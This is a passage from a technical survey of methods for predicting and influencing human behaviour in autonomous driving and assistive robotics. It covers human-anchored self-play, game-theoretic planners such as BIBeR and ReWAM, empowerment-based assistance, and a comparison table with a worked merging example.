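| Imitation learning | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

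With 30 minutes of human data, cars collided less often and less violently. The share of at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3 to 2.0 per cent. The cars took 64 steps on average to finish a drive instead of 38, because they no longer rushed. But they left the road more often, so the share of drives that succeeded without an accident hardly changed (96.8 per cent, against 96.7 without human data).

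The imitation model scored highest for resemblance to human driving, at 0.755 against 0.725 for the anchored policy, but it collided more. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that resembling people doesn't guarantee usefulness.

In the 200 hardest scenarios, the at-fault collision rate of the anchored policies rose to between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent. Because the recorded road users can't react, the main test doesn't show whether a policy correctly predicts how it influences people. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human behaviour, but with a large model of recorded traffic instead of a small cloned policy.

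### Learned predictors inside a game

Hybrid methods use a learned model to predict which paths other drivers might take, and game theory to work out how the robot's plan affects which one they choose. *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, BIBeR. A neural network proposes five paths for each nearby vehicle, with probabilities that don't depend on the robot's plan. A separate program generates 128 possible paths for the robot.

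BIBeR then scores each path with a hand-written reward for progress, comfort and keeping clear of other vehicles. It multiplies the path's weight by exp(c × reward), where c is a confidence between 0 and 1, and cycles through all the vehicles ten times. This is the noisily rational formula with a learned starting point and c in place of β.

Suppose the network gives a 30 per cent probability that the driver in the next lane brakes, and braking scores 2 more than keeping speed if the robot merges. One update raises the probability of braking to 76 per cent with c = 1, but only to 39 per cent with c = 0.2. BIBeR sets c by checking whether the adjusted forecast or the network's original one has matched each driver's movements better so far. If a driver's reactions don't match the adjusted forecast, the robot relies more on the original one and drives more cautiously.

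Distelzweig and colleagues tested BIBeR in 30 difficult lane changes among simulated drivers trained on recorded driving. It scored 70.03, while a planner that chose among the same kind of paths but assumed other vehicles keep a constant velocity scored 63.40. In routine driving with the same simulated drivers, BIBeR scored slightly lower (87.36 against 88.53 on one benchmark and 86.50 against 89.50 on another). The reward function for other drivers is still hand-written, so a missing feature can mislead BIBeR until a driver does something unexpected and its confidence falls.

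Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReWAM*, still treat driving as a game but learn the responses from recordings, because rewards for real driving are difficult to write down. Their model first predicts what every road user will do, then predicts each one's response to the others' predicted actions, and repeats this a few times. The method assumes that the recorded drivers were responding to each other as well as they could.

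*ReWAM* scored 90.6 on a benchmark built from real driving, compared with 89.1 for the system it extends. In the 553 scenes with the most intense interaction, it gained 4.59 points. Most of the benefit from repeated responses came in the second round. Other drivers can't react to the car in this benchmark, so the gains may not come from better predictions of their responses.

Other driving systems use language models to interpret traffic. Ma and colleagues describe models that connect camera images with words, so the system can reason about traffic rules and other road users' behaviour before it acts. They object that a decision can make sense in words without any sound prediction of its physical consequences. One such system, ReCogDrive, scored 86.5 on the same benchmark when trained by imitation. That score rates the car's own driving, so it doesn't show how accurately a language model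 would predict whether a particular driver will yield. Merker and colleagues suggested a more modest use, in which a language model proposes features for a reward model, but a designer can check those features.

### Helping without knowing the goal

A robot that assists someone can try to increase that person's control over their surroundings instead of inferring what they want. Researchers call this control empowerment. When each action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different situations the person can bring about in a given number of steps. Someone who can reach three places from a room has an empowerment of log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. If the robot opens another door and the person can then reach six places, their empowerment rises to 2.58 bits.

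*AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment, 2020) adds this measure to the reward used to train an assistant, and was the first work to test the idea with real users. In the motorway example, a car rewarded for preserving its passenger's options would stay where it could still take the next exit, even though illness was not on its list of reasons to stop.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) proves that maximising a form of empowerment guarantees a lower bound on a person's average reward over many possible reward functions, provided the person is noisily rational and the robot looks far enough ahead. The robot doesn't need to know the reward function, but the proof assumes that the person has one and mostly acts on it.

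More options aren't always better, since someone who wants a door closed for privacy would not want a robot to open it. A designer also has to decide which differences between situations count. The method makes little sense for other drivers, because a car that maximised their options would always give way, as the frozen robot does.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Data needed | Unfamiliar situations | The robot's own influence | Ease of inspection | Assumption about people |
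|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Least | Extrapolates from its features, sometimes wrongly | Predicted from the start if a feature covers it | Good: readable weights | They roughly maximise a sum of the listed features |
| Black-box model | About ten times more in the 2019 study, from the right encounters | Unreliable | Predicted only if the recordings contain it | Poor, but its forecasts can be tested | They act as they did in the recordings |
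| Learned strategy summary | Repeated interactions with people or simulated partners | Adapts over several interactions | Learned by trial | Poor: the summary has no named meaning | They keep one strategy per interaction |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Recordings of people together | Avoids actions that nobody recorded | Pieced together from recorded responses | Poor | New partners respond like recorded ones |
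| Simulated partners and self-play | Little or no human data, but years of simulated experience | Good if training was varied enough | Learned from simulated partners, who may differ from people | Readable rewards, opaque policy | They resemble some simulated partner |
| Learned predictor in a game | Many recordings, and sometimes hand-written rewards | Depends on the predictor and the game | Predicted through the game | Partial | They respond sensibly to each other |
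| Empowerment | A model of the surroundings | No list of goals to fall outside | Counts only effects on the person's options | The measure is readable, the trained policy less so | They benefit from having more control |

A designer with few recordings of merges has good reason to start with a reward model, because the alternatives need either those recordings or a simulator whose drivers resemble real ones. A household robot that sees the same family every day can gather enough experience to learn a summary of their behavior. Methods that output only the robot's actions are harder to test, because they don't predict a probability of braking that can be compared with what drivers did. A car that might cause a crash needs a fallback that plans for the worst case, whichever of these methods it uses.

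Swamy and colleagues hoped for methods that rely on a reward model while data are scarce and on a more flexible model later. In the driving example, the designer could treat the reward model's forecast of 0.864, for drivers who eased off three times, as if it were the average of ten earlier merges. Each new merge updates that average. After one refusal, the forecast drops to 0.785, below the threshold of 0.833, and the robot stops merging ahead of such drivers. If the designer counts the forecast as 50 merges instead, the robot stops only after two refusals in a row at the start.

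That protects the robot from assertive drivers, but even attentive drivers refuse 11.9 per cent of the time. A robot that stops merging after unlucky early refusals collects no more data and cannot correct its estimate, just as the black-box robot in the 2019 study never discovered that drivers would make room. Recordings of merges between human drivers would let the robot keep updating its estimate without the risk of merging.
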